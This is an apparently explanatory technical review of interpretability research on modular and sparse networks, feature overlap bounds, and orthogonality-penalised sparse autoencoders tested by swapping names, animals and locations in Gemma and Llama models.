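Gendron and colleagues also drew a causal graph of the training process, which makes the joint-training objection precise. The specialised modules never feed into each other, but one can influence another through training. The output of one affects the error, the error changes the weights of the common module, and the common module affects the error at the next step, which may update the other specialised module. Removing the common module would cut this path, but they kept the module and relied on the penalty to weaken the connection.

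The model was tested on two sets of reasoning puzzles, ACRE and RAVEN, which describe figures in either ordinary text or symbols. The table shows accuracy on puzzles that differ from the training puzzles.

| Change from training | Format | One fine-tuned model | Modular model | Common module alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE: new combinations of shape and colour | Text | 83% | 66% | 85% |
| | Symbols | 88% | 93% | 94% |
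| ACRE: more positive examples | Text | 91% | 63% | 92% |
| | Symbols | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| RAVEN: four figures | Text | 67% | 70% | 63% |
| | Symbols | 74% | 70% | 69% |
| RAVEN: one figure inside another | Text | 67% | 52% | 55% |
| | Symbols | 20% | 23% | 24% |

The modular model beat the single model in four of the eight comparisons, but averaged 66% compared with the single model's 73%. A variant that kept both specialists active on every input averaged 74%, even though it lacked the causal separation that motivated the design. Gendron and colleagues had the resources for only one fine-tuning run per task, so small differences may be due to chance. The results don't show that separating the modules made the model more robust.

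On the ACRE puzzles, the router perfectly separated text inputs from symbolic ones, so the specialists were modules for input formats rather than causal mechanisms.

The modules' states also remained correlated, especially on test data, although the measured mutual information had fallen below 0.0001. Independent states would be uncorrelated, so the researchers' estimate, made from small batches, probably missed some of the dependence. Gendron and colleagues conclude that all the modules still relied on a general mechanism from LLaMA2's original training. This is plausible because the modules are copies of one model, but correlated states do not prove it. Two modules with unrelated weights can have correlated states because they process the same text, just as altitude and temperature are correlated even though their mechanisms are separate.

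Training the model on ACRE and then on RAVEN was a more informative test. The modular model's accuracy on the original ACRE puzzles in symbols fell only from 95% to 90%, while a single model trained in the same order ended at 38%. On the text versions, however, the modular model's accuracy fell from 65% to 9%, close to the single model's 8%. Gendron and colleagues report that the router had protected the specialist modules from the new training, but that the step combining the modules had changed. An unchanged module can therefore lose its effect when a shared component changes.

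### Swapping parts of generated images

In all these systems, the researchers chose the boundaries between modules in advance. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, instead looked for modules in trained image generators. These generators turn a list of random numbers into an image through a series of layers. Each layer consists of channels, which are grids of activations.

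Their definition compares a change to the image with a change inside the network. Let v be the activations of a layer and g(v) the image that the later layers produce from them. A transformation T, which turns any image the generator can produce into another such image, is *intrinsically disentangled* with respect to a group of channels if

T(g(v)) = g(T′(v))

for some T′ that changes only those channels. For example, T might replace one hairstyle with another, and T′ would make the corresponding change in a group of "hair" channels.

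Besserve and colleagues call a group of channels modular if every activation pattern possible in the group can occur with every pattern possible in the rest of the layer. Any change to the group that stays within its usual range then produces an image the generator could already make. The definition does not require statistical independence. In the example of the printed objects, red cubes are common and blue cubes are rare, but colour and shape still count as modular because every combination occurs. They would not count as modular if no printer could make a blue cube.

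The definition is weaker than that of an isolated intervention. All the channels of a layer together always form a module, since replacing them all produces a different image. For a smaller group, researchers still have to check that a change affects only one concept.

To make such changes, the researchers combined two generated images:

1. Generate images A and B from different random numbers and save their activations at one layer.
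2. Take the activations of A, but replace those of the chosen channels with the ones from B.
3. Run the remaining layers to produce a hybrid image.

Taking the replacement values from a real run keeps each group of channels within its usual range, but the two groups may still have a combination of values that does not occur in any real run.

To decide which channels belong together, Besserve and colleagues swapped one channel at a time between many pairs of images and recorded how much each pixel changed on average. They smoothed these maps, kept the most strongly affected quarter of the pixels in each, and grouped channels with similar maps using non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each map as a sum of a few template patterns. For a face generator, three groups gave stable results. When the researchers repeated the grouping on partly different channels, more than 90% of the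 shared channels received the same label. The agreement dropped considerably with four groups.

In a variational autoencoder trained on photographs of celebrities, the three groups of channels corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. Replacing image A's face channels with image B's gave A the facial features of B but kept A's hair. The groups matched familiar concepts less well in another generator, where one group combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head. In a third generator, which produced more realistic images, swapping channels had a noticeable effect only when the researchers swapped them in two successive layers.

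The hybrids from this third generator looked nearly as realistic as its normal output. On a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, they were 2% to 16% further from real photographs than the normal output was. This measure does not test isolation, because a swap that changed both the hair and the nose could still produce a realistic face.

BigGAN, which generates many kinds of objects, also produced meaningful hybrids. One combination of a koala and a teddy bear showed a teddy bear in a tree. Such images suggest that the network can handle combinations it rarely or never produces by itself. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) makes a related prediction, based on the ICM principle, that intervening on a generator's inputs should produce valid images if those inputs recover the noise terms behind the true causal variables. However, a valid hybrid does not prove that the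 swapped channels represent a causal variable.

These generators are the best evidence here that ordinary training can produce usable modules, since most of them had no training objective for modularity. But the method is limited to concepts that occupy a specific region of the image. Its theoretical justification assumes that each module has some pixels that no other module affects, so a change in lighting, which affects every pixel, would not fit. Text has no comparable pixel map for grouping the parts of a language model.

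### Training with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, which removes the corresponding connections. They did not decide in advance what the modules should be. After training, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could perform a simple task. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well.

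A small circuit that can perform a task may not be the one the full model uses. Gao and colleagues therefore removed the circuit's units and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task fell severely, which shows that the model depends on the circuit. An isolated intervention would also have to preserve the model's other abilities, and a small circuit makes this easier only if other tasks do not use the same units.

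In a dense model, one weight can contribute differently to many circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in a sparse model trained on computer code, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. This supports the view that sparse training makes a model's parts more separate, but an explainable weight may still affect several concepts.

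Both results come from models trained to be sparse, but most models that researchers steer, including Gemma 2 2B, are dense. Gao and colleagues propose connecting the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between them. The sparse model and bridges are also trained so that computations that switch between sparse and dense layers predict text well. An engineer might then find a concept in the sparse model and use a bridge to change it in the dense one, where the concept's direction may overlap with many others.

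## How overlapping features spread an intervention

For a given method of reading the features, the feature dictionary determines how much editing one feature interferes with the others.

### Spill between two features

Let Z be the list of feature strengths, and suppose that the activation is exactly X = DZ, where the columns f₁, f₂, … of the dictionary D have length one. Reading every feature with its own direction, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, gives

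Ẑ = DᵀX = DᵀDZ = GZ

Dᵀ is the transpose of D, and the entry of G in row k and column j is the inner product of f_k and f_j. Adding δ to the strength of feature j therefore changes the reading of feature k by δ times that inner product.

For example, the features f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.3, 0.954) are about 73° apart and have an inner product of 0.3. They start with strengths 2 and 1, and we then add 1 to the strength of the first.

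| | True strengths | Readings with f₁ and f₂ | Readings with dual vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2 and 1 | 2.3 and 1.6 | 2 and 1 |
| After the edit | 3 and 1 | 3.3 and 1.9 | 3 and 1 |

The edit raises the second reading by 0.3, although the second feature's strength has not changed. The readings were also wrong before the edit, because each includes 0.3 times the strength of the other feature.

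The last column uses different reading directions. The dual vector of a feature has an inner product of 1 with that feature and 0 with all the others. For the second feature, it is

g₂ = (f₂ − 0.3f₁) / (1 − 0.3²)

Adding any amount of f₁ to the activation does not change the reading with g₂. Every feature has a dual vector if the features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For such features, orthogonality is sufficient but not necessary to prevent spill.

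Dual vectors amplify any noise in the activation because they are longer than the features. For two features with inner product c, the length is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.05 for an inner product of 0.3 but rises to 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. Correcting for moderate overlap therefore amplifies noise only slightly, but nearly parallel features are hard to tell apart in practice.

Dual vectors cannot remove all the spill when there are more features than dimensions. The three directions a, b and c in the plane, 120° apart, add up to zero, so any vector that has an inner product of 1 with a must have inner products with b and c that add up to −1. The best compromise is −½ for each, which we get by reading with a itself.

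Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the general limit. With d features in m dimensions, and any linear readout that registers each feature at its full strength, the mean squared cross-talk between features is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

This is a version of the Welch bound, a classic lower limit on how much vectors overlap. For three features in a plane, the bound equals ¼, the square of −½. Borobia and colleagues also give a formula for any dictionary's best linear readout, which is a rescaled form of the dual vectors. A network could use this readout to avoid some of the spill that Dᵀ produces, but no linear readout can go below the bound.

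### From feature readings to model outputs

Miller and colleagues prove a bound on how much this spill can change a model's output. Their causal graph has two branches, Z → Y and Z → X → Ŷ. Y is the correct output, which depends directly on the feature strengths, while Ŷ is the model's output, which depends on them only through the activation X. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The activation is X = DZ, and all the feature directions have length one.
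- Z is exogenous, so no other variable in the graph causes it, and an edit to one strength leaves the other strengths alone.
- A fixed matrix A turns the strengths into scores AZ, and the correct probabilities come from these scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales the results to add up to 1.
- The model uses the same A and the same softmax but applies them to the readings Ẑ = GZ.

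An intervention adds δ to Z_j. The mismatch is the squared distance between the correct probabilities and the model's probabilities after the intervention. Averaged over the choice of feature j, the theorem states that

average mismatch ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ²(d − 1)μ(D)

Here E is the average over Z, I is the identity matrix, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. The self-coherence μ(D) is the mean squared inner product between different features. The first term is present even without an edit, and the second grows with the size of the edit. Both are zero if all the features are orthogonal.

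The proof follows the error from the readings to the probabilities:

1. After the edit, the strengths are Z + δe_j, where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The correct scores are A(Z + δe_j) and the model's scores are AG(Z + δe_j), so they differ by A(G − I)(Z + δe_j).
2. The length of this difference is at most ‖A‖ times the length of (G − I)(Z + δe_j).
3. Softmax at least halves distances, so the probabilities differ by at most half as much as the scores.
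4. Squaring gives a factor of ¼. The squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, so separating Z from δe_j turns ¼ into ½.
5. The entries of (G − I)e_j are the inner products of feature j with every other feature. Averaging their summed squares over all j gives (d − 1)μ(D).

The constant in the third step comes from a property that Nair proves for a wide family of distance measures in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025). Earlier analyses typically used a constant of 1, which would make the bound four times as large.

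The baseline term becomes simpler if K features, chosen uniformly at random, are active at a time, and their strengths are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The bound is then

½‖A‖² (d − 1)μ(D)(Kσ² + δ²)

Self-coherence now multiplies the whole expression, which is the theoretical case for penalising it. But the extra assumptions fit an SAE poorly. TopK keeps the largest of tens of thousands of scores, and these are nearly always positive, so the strengths do not average to zero. Concepts also tend to occur together, as forks and knives do. Cross-talk from several active features can then add up, whereas in the formula it cancels on average. If the strengths did have mean zero, the cross term in step 4 would vanish on average, and the ½ in the simplified bound could be ¼.

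The bound is loose in the earlier example if each of the two features has its own output token, with the feature's strength as the token's score. After the edit, the correct probability of the first token is 0.88, but the model gives it 0.80. The squared distance between the correct output and the model's output is 0.012, while the two terms of the bound add up to 0.27.

Most of this mismatch existed before the edit, when the correct probability was 0.73 and the model's was 0.67. The edit raises the correct probability by 0.15 and the model's by 0.13. The quantity in the theorem therefore measures more than the intervention's effect, because a model that reads its features badly has a large mismatch even when δ is zero.

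### A simulation with twelve features

Miller and colleagues illustrate the theorem by comparing three dictionaries of 12 features in 8 dimensions, with a matrix A of random numbers. The table adds the Welch floor for this size and the factor (d − 1)μ from the bound, both calculated from the formulas above.

| Dictionary | Self-coherence μ | (d − 1)μ |
|---|---|---|
| Welch floor | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Eight orthogonal features and four mixtures of them | 0.071 | 0.8 |
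| Random directions | 0.138 | 1.5 |
| Small variations on one direction | 0.855 | 9.4 |

The mismatch was smaller for dictionaries with lower self-coherence. Miller and colleagues point out that the bounds were not tight, but the bounds put the three dictionaries in the same order as the mismatch did. The simulated model follows the theorem's equations, including the reading with Dᵀ, so the result illustrates the algebra and is not evidence about trained networks.

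The dictionary with the lowest self-coherence has two pairs of features that overlap heavily, which the average conceals. Each of its four extra features is a mixture of two neighbouring orthogonal ones, in proportions that Miller and colleagues specify. Those proportions imply that two of the extra features each have an inner product of 0.95 with an original feature. Adding 1 to either of these extra features changes the reading of its neighbour by 0.95, so an engineer who chose one of these pairs would get almost no isolation.

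Borobia and colleagues give an extreme example of the same point. If a dictionary consists of several copies of one set of orthogonal directions, its mean squared overlap is exactly at the Welch floor, yet no readout can distinguish a feature from its copies. The average overlap can therefore be low even when particular features are completely confused with each other, and an engineer usually cares about particular features.

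### Overlap without harm

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the harm that overlap can do, so it doesn't prove that overlap does any. Suppose the two features in the example start with strengths 1 and 2 instead, and we again add 1 to the first. The correct scores are 2 and 2, and the model's are 2.6 and 2.6. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so both pairs give a 50–50 output and the mismatch is zero, even though the bound is still 0.27.

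Assuming that the network reads its features with Dᵀ is a more serious limitation, since training does not force it to. Suppose the correct scores depend on the features only through the activation, so that A = BD for some matrix B. A later layer could apply B directly to X, without recovering the individual strengths, and get BX = BDZ = AZ, which is exactly right however much the features overlap. Adding δf_j to the activation would then change the scores by the correct amount too. A researcher who measured with Dᵀ would still see spill in the readings Ẑ that looked like interference, even though it had no effect on the output.

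This is not always possible. An activation with m dimensions cannot supply scores that depend on the features in more than m independent ways. If more are needed, a linear reader will unavoidably make some error. Self-coherence does not determine whether this happens in a particular model, so it has to be tested empirically.

The theorem also assumes that Z is exogenous, so no strength causes another. The result therefore covers only causally unrelated concepts, such as the writer's name and the number of pages in the letter problem. It does not cover edits that should change a second concept too, as forcing rain also wets the street. It also leaves out any nonlinear processing between the activation and the final softmax.

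### The bound at the size of Gemma's dictionary

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for a dictionary of realistic size. Gemma's SAE has d = 65,536 features for m = 2,304 dimensions, the model width given in Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). The calculations below apply the published formulas to these two numbers, which Miller and colleagues do not do.

Haikin and Zamir (2018), in *Frame Moments and Welch Bound with Erasures*, describe the Welch bound as a lower limit on the root mean square overlap between vectors of length one. For this dictionary, it gives

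(d − 1)μ ≥ d/m − 1 = 65,536/2,304 − 1 ≈ 27.4

Dividing by d − 1 and taking the square root gives a typical overlap of 0.0205, so adding δ to one feature changes a typical other reading by about 2% of δ. Together, the changes to all 65,535 other readings form a vector about 5.2 (√27.4) times as long as the intended change, even in the best possible dictionary.

Random directions come close to this minimum. Their average squared overlap is 1/m, which makes (d − 1)μ about 28.4, less than 4% above the minimum. An orthogonality penalty can therefore barely reduce overlap below that of random directions, so it helps only to the extent that training has pushed features closer together than random directions would be.

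Borobia and colleagues found evidence that training raises the cross-talk between features above the Welch floor. They examined 40 released matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders and 16 from inside a language model. With the best linear readout for each matrix, the mean squared cross-talk was between 0.6% and 20% above the floor, while random directions were within 0.05% of it. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed within 0.7% of the floor in all ten layers tested. The excess therefore seems to come from what the model has learned rather than from how the SAE is fitted, although this comparison rests on a single pair of models. Reading the features with Dᵀ, which is not the best readout for most dictionaries, may make the excess larger.

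The squared distance between two lists of probabilities can never exceed 2, the value when each puts all its probability on a different token. A bound of 2 or more is therefore no constraint at all. At the Welch floor, the simplified bound reaches 2 when

‖A‖²(Kσ² + δ²) = 4/27.4 ≈ 0.146

If we ignore the baseline term, this happens at ‖A‖·|δ| ≈ 0.38. This product is the largest change an edit of size δ could make to the scores, measured as the length of the vector of changes. Raising one token's score by 0.38 multiplies that token's odds by less than 1.5. Replacing one name with another in a generated text usually requires a much larger change. At ‖A‖·|δ| = 1, the bound is 13.7, nearly seven times the largest possible mismatch.

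Using the sharper constant of ¼ raises the limit only from 0.38 to 0.54, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the edits engineers would want to make at this scale. Such edits may still work well, since the bound was loose even in the small examples. But when the true value cannot exceed 2, reducing the bound from, say, 50 to 30 is not by itself a reason to expect better interventions, so the case for the penalty at this scale has to come from experiments.

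### How selection can remove small overlaps

The bound is large because it sums tiny changes in tens of thousands of readings, almost all of them for inactive features. Discarding weak readings, as TopK does, would avoid most of this error.

An early analysis of this kind of selection comes from Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. They treat the overlap between features as noise in the readings and ask when the K largest readings still belong to the K features that are really present. If M is the largest overlap between any two features, and all the active strengths are positive, selection is certain to succeed when

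K × M ≤ (smallest active strength) / (2 × largest active strength)

Once we know which features are active, we can ignore the rest. Twenty active features in 2,304 dimensions are normally linearly independent, so they have dual vectors within their own group, and these recover the features' strengths exactly. Makhzani and Frey discuss an algorithm that selects the active features, then recovers their strengths by inversion. The Welch bound does not prevent this, because it limits linear readouts and selection is not linear.

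For K = 20, however, the guarantee has strict conditions. M must be at most 0.025 even when all the active strengths are equal. At M = 0.0205, the weakest active feature must still be at least 82% as strong as the strongest.

Typical cases are much easier than this worst case. If the 65,536 directions are random and 20 features are active with strength 1, cross-talk in an inactive reading has a standard deviation of about 0.09. By a rough calculation, the largest inactive reading is near 0.4. The weakest active reading is around 0.8, so TopK would normally pick the right 20 features.

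A strong edit can undo this protection. In the same example, raising one feature to about six or seven times the ordinary strength produces enough cross-talk for some inactive features to overtake active ones. TopK would then start to drop features that are present.

Trained dictionaries may tolerate fewer active features than random ones. For each of their 40 matrices, Borobia and colleagues calculated a number of active features at which no linear score with a fixed cut-off can reliably detect every feature. These numbers ranged from 13 to 45, and each was 4 to 40 lower than for random directions of the same shape. The result concerns the worst feature in the worst combination, and TopK uses no fixed cut-off, so an SAE with 20 active features may still work in ordinary use.

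In the experiments of Miller and colleagues, TopK selects the features, the edit changes their strengths, and the decoder then builds the new activation. Because the edit comes after TopK, TopK cannot filter out its spill. Later layers receive the overlapping directions as they are, and small overlaps disappear only if those layers also suppress weak signals. ReLU can do this, as it did for the negative readings of the three directions in the plane, but nobody can tell from the dictionary alone whether a given model's later layers do so for a given feature.

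### When an activation has only one sparse code

Selection presupposes that there is a right answer to find. If two different sets of 20 features could produce the same activation, an engineer could not know which concepts were present, let alone change one of them. Miller and colleagues restate a classic condition that rules this out. If

K < ½(1 + 1/M)

then no activation has two different codes with at most K active features each.

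To see why, suppose two such codes produced the same activation. D would map their difference, which involves at most 2K features, to zero, so those features would be linearly dependent. But each feature has an inner product of 1 with itself and at most M, in absolute value, with each of the other 2K − 1. If (2K − 1)M is less than 1, these overlaps are too small for any nonzero combination of the features to equal zero, so the features must be linearly independent.

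For K = 20, the condition requires M, the largest overlap, to be below 1/39, or about 0.0256. M is at least as large as the root mean square overlap, so the Welch floor of 0.0205 applies to it too. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) gives a similar rule of thumb that M cannot be much below 1/√m, here 1/48 or about 0.0208, when there are at least twice as many features as dimensions.

The worst pair among more than two billion can therefore overlap at most 25% more than the theoretical minimum of 0.0205. Reaching that minimum would require every pair to overlap equally, in an arrangement that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls an equiangular tight frame. According to *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019), such arrangements exist for only some combinations of size and dimension, so the minimum may be unattainable here.

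With this many pairs, the largest overlap between random directions would be around 0.13, which is well outside the window. The condition would guarantee uniqueness only for codes with up to four active features. Lowering the average overlap with a penalty may not help, because a single pair of nearly parallel features breaks the condition.

The condition is sufficient for unique codes but far stricter than necessary. Any 2,304 random directions in 2,304 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so a random dictionary has unique codes with up to 1,152 active features. Low overlap mainly makes codes more stable, which uniqueness alone does not guarantee. If M were at the floor and K were 20, the distance between two activations would be at least 0.45 times the distance between their codes, so a little noise could not make very different codes look alike.

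The condition ensures that an activation has only one sparse code in the dictionary D, but another dictionary might represent the same activations just as sparsely with different features. A unique code therefore doesn't show that its features are the concepts the model uses.

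## Training language models around nearly orthogonal features

Miller and colleagues trained four versions of Gemma 2 2B that differed only in the strength of the penalty on overlap between features, then edited features in each to test whether the penalty helps an engineer.

### Two stages of fine-tuning

They placed an existing SAE after layer 12 of the model's 26 layers and kept 20 of its 65,536 features active at each token. Nothing bypasses the SAE, so everything the later layers receive passes through those features.

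In the first stage, they fine-tuned the SAE on MetaMathQA, a set of about 395,000 mathematics problems with worked answers. The quantity to minimise was

‖x̂ − x‖² / ‖x‖² + λ × (sum of ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩² over pairs of features)

The first term is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that outputs nothing. The penalty strength λ was 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. Since the dictionary has more than two billion pairs of features, each training step penalised only the roughly 524,000 pairs among 1,024 randomly drawn features, so each pair came up about once every 4,100 steps. For 1,024 random unit vectors, the sum would be about 227, so even the largest λ would add only 0.02 to the loss.

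In the second stage, they froze the decoder and trained the rest of the system, including the SAE's encoder, to predict the next token on the same problems. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a compact correction to each weight matrix. The first stage took about 8 hours on four GPUs, and the second took another 16.

Overlap between active features was highest without the penalty and fell as λ rose. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, did not differ significantly between the four models. It was just below the 66.5% to 77.7% that MetaMathQA's developers reported for models with seven billion weights. MetaMathQA contains reworked versions of GSM8K's training problems, so this test is close to what the models were trained on.

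The model trained with the strictest penalty also used only about two thirds as many features as the model trained without one. Miller and colleagues suggest that orthogonal features cover the same space more efficiently, but say that the unused features could also be an artefact of training. Either way, the models differ in the number of features they use as well as in the angles between them.

The method has had little success outside mathematics so far. In preliminary runs on Wikipedia text, the model with the SAE predicted held-out text about as well as a model fine-tuned without one, but it often generated factually wrong passages, a problem the other model did not have. The researchers suspect that general text involves more concepts than the SAE has features.

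### Swapping one name for another

For the main test, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that stood for male first names and chose 30 GSM8K problems about a man or boy. They wrote each name into each problem and swapped the name's feature for each of the other 11, which gives 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. Wherever the old name's feature was active, they set it to zero and set the new name's feature to a fixed strength, called the insertion value. They tried a range of values and settled on 200.

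The new name then appeared in 74.9% of the generated solutions at the strictest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Variations of a name counted as correct, such as "Jerome" for the Jerry feature, because the model used one feature for them. Arithmetic accuracy again did not differ significantly.

A gap of 12.7 points is about 500 of the 3,960 cases, but the cases share 12 features and 30 problems, so they provide much less evidence than 3,960 independent cases would. The researchers also report only one trained model per penalty. Their error bars come from resampling the test data, so they do not show how much the result would change if someone repeated the training with another random seed.

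The published list of problems contains wrong answers. In one problem, 4, 7 and 5 gallons are removed from 24 gallons of root beer, and four people share the rest. Each gets 2 gallons, but the listed answer is 350. In another, a man waits 145 minutes for a train, but the listed answer is 27. Both listed answers belong to problems that held the same positions in the first version of the list, before the researchers replaced seven of the 30 problems. If the evaluation used the list as printed, it understated the accuracy of all four models, but the count of names would not change.

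The accuracy figures are a weak test of isolation. As in the letter problem, the name does not cause the answer, so an edit that does nothing scores as well as a correct one. The name count measures whether the intended change happened, but not interference, which is unintended change to other features. A feature could become easier to insert without interfering any less with others.

Miller and colleagues therefore added two measures of side effects. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, divided by the length of the reference text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ, here over the SAE's features. Less interference should raise ROUGE-L recall and lower the divergence. On the names, the two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty, so the side effects did not shrink steadily as the penalty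 grew.

All four models went through the retraining, so the comparison between penalties is fair. But the retraining also gave their later layers a full pass through the dataset to learn to read the new directions. The experiment is therefore about how to build an editable model, and it doesn't show whether an unmodified Gemma keeps its concepts in nearly orthogonal directions.

### Animals, locations and a second model

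Miller and colleagues repeated the swap with five animals and five locations, such as a school and a library. The published problem lists imply 320 cases for animals and 140 for locations.

| Penalty λ | Animals: ROUGE-L recall | Animals: divergence | Locations: ROUGE-L recall | Locations: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
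| 10⁻⁵ | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

The strictest penalty clearly beats no penalty on one measure for each concept. For animals, the wording stays closer, but the confidence intervals for the divergence overlap. For locations, the divergence falls, but the wording does not improve.

How often the new concept appeared depended heavily on the insertion value:

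| Insertion value | Animals, no penalty | Animals, strictest | Locations, no penalty | Locations, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.3% | 48.7% | 42.1% | 22.9% |
| 50 | 92.2% | 91.2% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 93.8% | 58.6% | 55.7% |
| 200 | 90.6% | 93.4% | 60.0% | 56.4% |
| 300 | 79.7% | 91.2% | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| 500 | 54.4% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 56.4% |

With animals, the penalty seems to hurt at low insertion values and help at high ones. A simple explanation is that a unit of insertion has a weaker effect in the strictest model, so it takes a larger value both to bring in the new animal and to degrade the output. With each model at its own best value, the results are 93.8% and 92.2%, a difference of five cases out of 320. The same could be partly true of the names, because the only values tested near 200 were 150 and 300.

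The swap also left the old animal in solutions more often at low insertion values. At a value of 10, the old animal appeared in 34.4% of solutions from the strictest model and 14.7% from the unpenalised one. At 100 and 200, it never appeared in either model's solutions. The researchers had set the old feature to zero in every case, so other parts of the activation must still have carried some information about the animal.

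At an insertion value of 200, accuracy on the animal problems was higher with the strictest penalty (72.5% against 62.8%). But the gap was even wider at a value of 10, where the edit is weakest (78.4% against 60.0%), so part of it may have nothing to do with the edit. Measuring accuracy on the same problems without any edit would help to show how much.

The clearest negative result is for locations. At all eight insertion values reported, the new location appeared less often with the strictest penalty than with no penalty. The researchers explain the low figures by noting that a worked answer often doesn't need to mention the place. This would lower the figures for every model, but it doesn't explain why they were lower with the strictest penalty. At an insertion value of 200, the gap is only five cases out of 140, which is weak evidence that the penalty does harm.

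The results are more favourable for Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model. Its SAE has 14,336 features and sits after layer 12 of 16. In 180 name swaps with an insertion value of 20, the new name appeared more often with each increase in the penalty, and the researchers report the trend as significant. Each of the four versions sometimes kept the old name, but the two with the strictest penalties did so significantly less often. Accuracy seemed somewhat better with little or no penalty, though the error bars were too wide to establish a difference.

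The benefit for inserting names appeared in two models with different SAEs, so a lucky training run is less likely to be the whole explanation. The benefit did not extend to locations, and for animals it nearly disappeared when each model had a suitable insertion value.

### Claims in the first version

The first version appeared in February 2026 as *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*. Its name-swap result was similar, with the new name appearing in 70.9% of cases at the strictest penalty and 60.1% without a penalty. However, it made the stronger claim that an engineer could intervene on one concept "without affecting others". Its only evidence about side effects on the rest of the text was the accuracy of the arithmetic. The revision adds the two interference measures, the other two groups of concepts and the second model.

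The first version also claimed that the penalty leads to identifiable features and ensures a unique decomposition. That claim relied on the classic uniqueness condition, which fails if even one pair of features has an inner product of 0.5. Such a pair adds only 0.25 to the penalised sum, which would be 227 for random directions. Miller and colleagues did not report the largest overlap between features in their trained dictionaries.

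The two versions also define self-coherence differently. The first defines it as the largest overlap, which is the quantity required for the uniqueness condition. The revision defines it as the mean squared overlap, which matches both the penalty and the bound on interference. This change makes the argument about editing more consistent, but leaves uniqueness without support from the penalty.

The researchers also claimed that more orthogonal features stand for more distinct concepts. They had Llama 3.1 8B write a short explanation of each feature from snippets of text that activated it, then converted 1,000 explanations per model into vectors and measured how similar the vectors were. Similarity fell significantly as the penalty grew, but the effect was small, with all four averages between about 0.58 and 0.60.

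Individual features did not become easier to explain. When Llama had to match an explanation to one of five snippets, it succeeded about 40% of the time regardless of the penalty, compared with 20% for random guessing. The explanations could also mislead. In the Aquaman edit, Llama described the feature as "Aquarium capacity or fish population size", but the feature also responded to "aquafaba", and inserting it produced a superhero, which an engineer relying on the explanation would not have predicted.

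### Do SAEs find the same features twice?

A more direct way to test whether a dictionary is unique is to train it again and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of ordinary SAEs trained from different random seeds and measured how closely each pair aligned. The pairs fell into two groups. Shared features had a close counterpart in the other SAE and tended to respond to similar text, while "orphan" features had only a poor match, usually with an unrelated meaning.

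Orphans were often quite interpretable rather than simply noise, so a single SAE probably misses many meaningful features that another run would find. An engineer who searches one SAE for a particular name's feature may not find it because of the SAE's random seed.

Miller and colleagues cite this problem as a motivation for their penalty, but their experiments do not test whether the penalty solves it. All four Gemma models began from the same SAE, so we would expect the same feature numbers to stand for the same names in each, as they did. A proper test would train several penalised SAEs from different seeds and count how many features they share.

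A second doubt is whether the features are basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. One of their tools is the meta-SAE, a second SAE trained to express each feature direction of the first as a combination of a few simpler ones. For example, a feature for red squares might split into one for red and one for squares. Changing that feature would then change two concepts at once, even if it were orthogonal to every other feature in the dictionary.

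*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports more optimistic results. If a set of indivisible features exists, larger SAEs should recover a greater number of stable ones, and the researchers found this pattern in two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. These results are compatible with the less optimistic ones, since SAEs may recover a stable core of features along with many others that depend on the seed and the dictionary size.

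### Penalising the closest pairs

An orthogonality penalty can also be applied to an SAE without retraining the language model, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) did in *OrtSAE*. They wanted to reduce two problems with SAEs. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding in cases covered by a more specific feature. For example, a feature for "starts with E" might respond to every such word except "elephant". In feature composition, independent concepts merge into one feature, as with the red square.

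The demand for sparsity encourages both. Suppose "starts with E" and "elephant" have orthogonal directions of length one, and the activation for the word "elephant" is their sum. An SAE can represent it with two features of strength 1, or with a single merged feature of strength 1.41 that points halfway between them. Merging means one feature is active instead of two. But the merged feature's cosine with each original direction is 0.71, so a penalty on similar directions discourages it.

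The penalty in OrtSAE is the average, over all features i, of

(largest cosine between fᵢ and another feature in its chunk)²

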